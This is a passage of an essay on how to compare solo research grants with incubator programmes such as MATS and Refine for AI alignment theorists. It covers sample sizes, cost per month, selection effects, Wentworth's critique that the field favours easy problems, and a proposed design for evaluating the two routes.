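Hits-based giving makes the sample problem much worse, because the results that justify the spending are rare. Imagine that 2% of the people on one route produce a major result and 5% of the people on the other. Nobody has measured either rate, but the gap would be large enough to matter, since the better route would yield two and a half times as many major results. A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level:

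n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.02 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.95] / (0.05 − 0.02)² ≈ 585

The experiment would need 585 people on each route, or 1,170 in total. According to EA Funds, the Long-Term Future Fund made just over 820 grants of every kind in nine years, and only a small part of them were for theory. At $40,000 each, the solo half of the experiment would cost $23.4 million, about two-thirds of everything the fund has given out. Refine would have needed 117 cohorts to supply the other half.

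Common outcomes are far easier to compare. About 55 people in each group are enough to tell a rate of 25% from one of 50%. A funder could learn within a few years which route leads more people to keep working on alignment theory, or to write a paper that others cite. These outcomes are proxies for what funders want, and a route could do well on them by producing people who work steadily on unimportant problems. John Wentworth thinks this has happened to most of the field, as described below.

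### What a month of research costs

The cost figures are more reliable. Smith's stipend was $6,667 a month, near the middle of what the fund paid theorists, although Smith was building tools and running experiments. MATS's latest published cost is $40,800 for each additional fellow in its 2026 programmes, up from the $35,000 Kidd quoted for summer 2025.

| Arrangement | Cost per person | Length | Cost per month |
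|---|---|---|---|
| Solo stipend (Smith) | $40,000 | 6 months | $6,667 |
| MATS, 12 weeks | $40,800 | 2.8 months | About $14,800 |
| MATS, 10 weeks | $40,800 | 2.3 months | About $17,700 |
| AFFINE seminar, as budgeted | About $5,100 | 1 month | About $5,100 |
| AFFINE's proposed full fellowship | About $144,000 | 11 months | About $13,100 |

The table has two MATS rows because MATS describes a 12-week main phase, but its autumn 2026 programme ran for ten weeks. The fellowship row comes from taking AFFINE's ideal budget of $1,616,120, subtracting the cost of the seminar, and dividing by about ten fellows. Nobody has funded that budget.

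For roughly the same $40,000, a funder can buy six months of a researcher's time alone or about three months with a mentor, an office and a cohort. For the incubator to be the better use of the money, each mentored month has to be worth a little over twice as much as a month alone. That is easy to believe for a newcomer who would otherwise spend four of the six months on a badly chosen problem, but hard to believe for Wentworth or Kosoy.

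Part of the MATS price pays for computing that a theorist doesn't need. MATS advertised a $5,000 monthly stipend, housing, meals, travel and an $8,000 monthly computing budget for its autumn fellows. Without the computing, a theory fellow might cost little more per month than a solo grantee, though the saving is probably less than the full computing budget. Over 12 weeks, the stipend and a fully spent computing budget would come to about $36,000, leaving less than $5,000 for everything else, including staff, so the average fellow can hardly be spending the whole computing budget.

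The price of a solo grant also excludes the hours that managers and referees spend on a decision and the year that many theorists spend writing unpaid posts before they apply. Refine's stipends totaled only about $45,000 for all five participants, but that figure excludes housing, travel and most of Shimi's working time for several months.

Cost per participant is also a poor guide to cost per researcher. AI Safety Camp spends roughly $600 to $3,000 on each participant. An assessment commissioned by its organisers put the cost of each new AI safety researcher at $12,000 to $30,000, which implies that one participant in ten or twenty becomes a researcher. Sam Holton pointed out that many people go to MATS after the camp. Both programmes contribute to these people's development, so dividing each programme's budget by the number of researchers it "produced" counts some of them twice.

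### Who gets in and who gets the credit

People in this field often take both routes. Shimi had a solo grant before Refine, Leake had one after it, and many MATS alumni go on to work independently. A comparison between "grantees" and "programme alumni" would therefore often compare the same people at different points in their careers.

When a theorist has had both kinds of support, an evaluator has to decide how to split the credit. Sempere mentions the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what each contributor adds over every possible order of arrival. Under this rule, Refine and the grant that followed it would each get half the credit for Leake's later work, whether the work needed both or either alone would have been enough. Sempere used the idea for Miles, who was earning about $12,000 a year from supporters on top of the fund's money. The cost was about 7 cents a view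 if the fund got all the credit, and Sempere thought it could be 30 cents on a stricter reckoning.

Selection is a bigger difficulty. Sempere took his finding about experience to mean that people often pursue something for free, show they can do it, and get paid for it later. A fund that pays such people will have a high success rate even if its money makes no difference. Suppose a fund picks people who would succeed 40% of the time unaided and raises this to 50%, while an incubator takes newcomers who would succeed 2% of the time and raises this to 12%. The fund's success rate is about four times the incubator's, but both have added ten percentage points. The incubator might even have done more for the field, because most of the fund's successes would have happened anyway.

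The incubator Refine also can't be credited with everything its participants did later, because it selected them from a pool of applicants and some were already working on alignment. In the comments on Conjecture's review of Refine, a reader asked whether anybody had statistics on other programmes meant to produce conceptual researchers, and Shimi knew of none. Kidd has also written that he knows of very little public impact analysis of AI safety organisations.

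The two routes are also hard to compare because their results depend on the people involved. Parikh thought the Long-Term Future Fund's record mostly reflected particular people's judgement, and Refine had a single mentor. Evaluating the fund or Refine would partly mean evaluating Habryka or Shimi, respectively, and a new fund or a second Refine would have different people.

### Whether funding favours easy problems

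Wentworth argues in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that the outcomes people can count reward the wrong work. Wentworth thinks most alignment researchers are like the drunk in the old joke who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because that is where the light is, and explains why with two imaginary newcomers who each go through a programme or get a short grant.

In Wentworth's example, Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when somebody has tampered with the sensors that people rely on. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, sees correctly that she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance. Bob works on debate, in which AIs argue against each other so that a person can judge between them. He has some small results, feels he is making progress, and continues. Funders can see the progress too, so they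 keep paying him. If this happens across a field, most of the people left are working on whatever was easy. Wentworth grants that the easy problems could happen to be the right ones, but the process would favour them either way.

A third newcomer, Carol, gives up on the hard core of the problem before any funder is involved. She glimpses it but cannot find a place to start, so she goes back to something easier and justifies the choice, for example by hoping that future AI systems will handle the rest.

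Wentworth blames recruitment too. Student clubs run by effective altruists have brought in ordinary science undergraduates, but Wentworth thinks progress on the hard problems takes roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a postdoctoral physicist. Wentworth had tried training people and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study. Shimi, by contrast, based Refine on the premise that much good conceptual work needs only basic mathematics and philosophy. If Wentworth is right, three months could never have been enough for most newcomers, and Refine's main mistake was admitting the wrong people.

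However, the argument supports longer funding and more patient judges rather than solo grants in particular, since Alice could lose a stipend as easily as a place on a programme. The AFFINE organisers similarly believe that newcomers who must deliver within months have to accept somebody else's framing of the problem to have anything to deliver.

The post was popular and annoyed many people. A reviewer who voted against it in LessWrong's annual review said it was wrong about checkable facts, such as the technical background of people at MATS. The reviewer thought much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is a sensible choice of problems that researchers can make progress on, and that most of the post was someone with a physicist's taste complaining that others had different taste. The reviewer also cited Leo Gao's reply that in many fields bad incentives make most work poor while a few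 people do good work anyway, so alignment isn't necessarily worse off than other fields. Another reviewer found the account of recruitment and flinching insightful, but thought people could also do excellent work by following their curiosity without trying to solve the problem directly.

Wentworth had praised ILIAD as a place where people were working on the right things. Oldenziel was flattered but still thought the blanket dismissal of mainstream work was silly, and he listed sparse autoencoders and debate among the parts he valued. He worried that the attack would make it harder to win support for theory.

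The most useful reply for a funder came from a researcher whose comment Oldenziel passed on. The researcher argued that people who disagree with the mainstream have to show that their approach does something, preferably in a concrete model or experiment. The researcher added that it is easy to fool oneself with beautiful ideas, and that trying to use them is a way to find out. On this view, theorists need stricter feedback than they get, and funders who shield them from it aren't helping them.

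Others in the discussion thought strict feedback would end the work before it matured. One pointed out that Einstein took about ten years to get from his first idea of relativity to the theory, and nearly gave up several times. Another asked how many people had been equally obsessed and patient about something that went nowhere. That question is hard to answer because nobody has a list of such people, and a funder cannot tell whether a theorist in a fourth unproductive year is one of them.

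Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2025), in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, agrees with much of Wentworth's picture. He tells newcomers that the most important problems attract less money and mentoring because they are "illegible", meaning that outsiders struggle to see their point or judge progress on them. He suggests also doing some work that is more legible. But he isn't very optimistic about agent foundations either. He compared the field to people in ancient Greece trying to reach the moon, with most agent foundations researchers as the mathematicians. Their work would eventually lead to the calculus needed to build a rocket, but it would take a very long time.

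Wentworth is probably right that a funder who counts outputs after six months will lose researchers who work on hard problems and keep those who work on easy ones. But the record of the Long-Term Future Fund only partly fits this. It paid Kosoy twice for research that its managers could not follow, and funded Wentworth partly on the principle that proven researchers should be left alone. Both had referees whom the managers trusted. The pressure towards easy problems is likely to be strongest on researchers without such referees, who are the people incubators are meant to help.

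Theorists can also get stricter feedback without running experiments. A theorist can say at the start what result would make them drop the approach, and Alice could write up exactly why she couldn't solve her problem. A careful account of a failed attempt is useful to the next person who tries, but she would get no credit for it under any of the scores above.

### What a better test would record

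A fair comparison would have to begin at the application, before anyone knows how things turned out. These are the records it would need, for both routes:

- **Everyone who applied**, including those turned down, with the scores they got. Rejected applicants are the best available evidence of what people do without the money.
- **What each person had already produced**, so that newcomers are compared with newcomers.
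- **Every other source of support**, before and after, including mentors and collaborators as well as money.
- **A target written in advance**, with the result that would count as a failure.
- **A verdict after two years and another after five**, from several researchers who disagree about alignment and who don't know which route the person took. They would need to discuss the work, since the experienced researchers in *TASTE* barely agreed with one another until they had.

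Hiding from judges whether a researcher had a grant or went through an incubator would be difficult in such a small field, where people recognise each other's work. The rest of the comparison is ordinary record-keeping. MATS contacted participants about five months after its spring 2024 extension ended and found that 75% had published something, counting forum posts and code. Sempere thought somebody could partly automate evaluations like his using the reports that grantees already send.

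The cleanest design would be a lottery in which a funder takes the applicants it finds hardest to decide between, funds half of them at random, and follows both halves. With about 55 applicants in each half, the funder could detect a doubling from 25% to 50% in some common outcome. Few theorists apply in any one round, so this would take years or several funders working together. The results would apply only to borderline applicants, but these are the applicants a donor most needs to know about, because their funding depends on the budget.

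The Long-Term Future Fund accidentally created a rough experiment when it raised its bar in late 2022 and began refusing applicants whose scores would have won them a grant that summer. Whoever holds the scores could now compare how the two groups have done, four years later. The comparison would be imperfect because other funders were cutting back over the same months, which left the refused applicants with fewer other sources of money. It would still be better evidence than anything published so far, and would take a few weeks of work.

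EA Funds has promised more reporting on the fund's replacement, the Transformative AI Fund. It plans quarterly reports that include an assessment of impact, with the first due before the end of 2026. It has also agreed to an outside evaluation in early 2027, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*. Giving What We Can will not carry over its 2023 verdict because the new fund has a different team and scope. Of the eight evaluators and funds that the charity approached in 2026, only one was ready to be evaluated that year. The Transformative AI Fund will be about six months old when it is evaluated, so the evaluation can look at how it chooses people, but most of its first grantees will not have finished their work.
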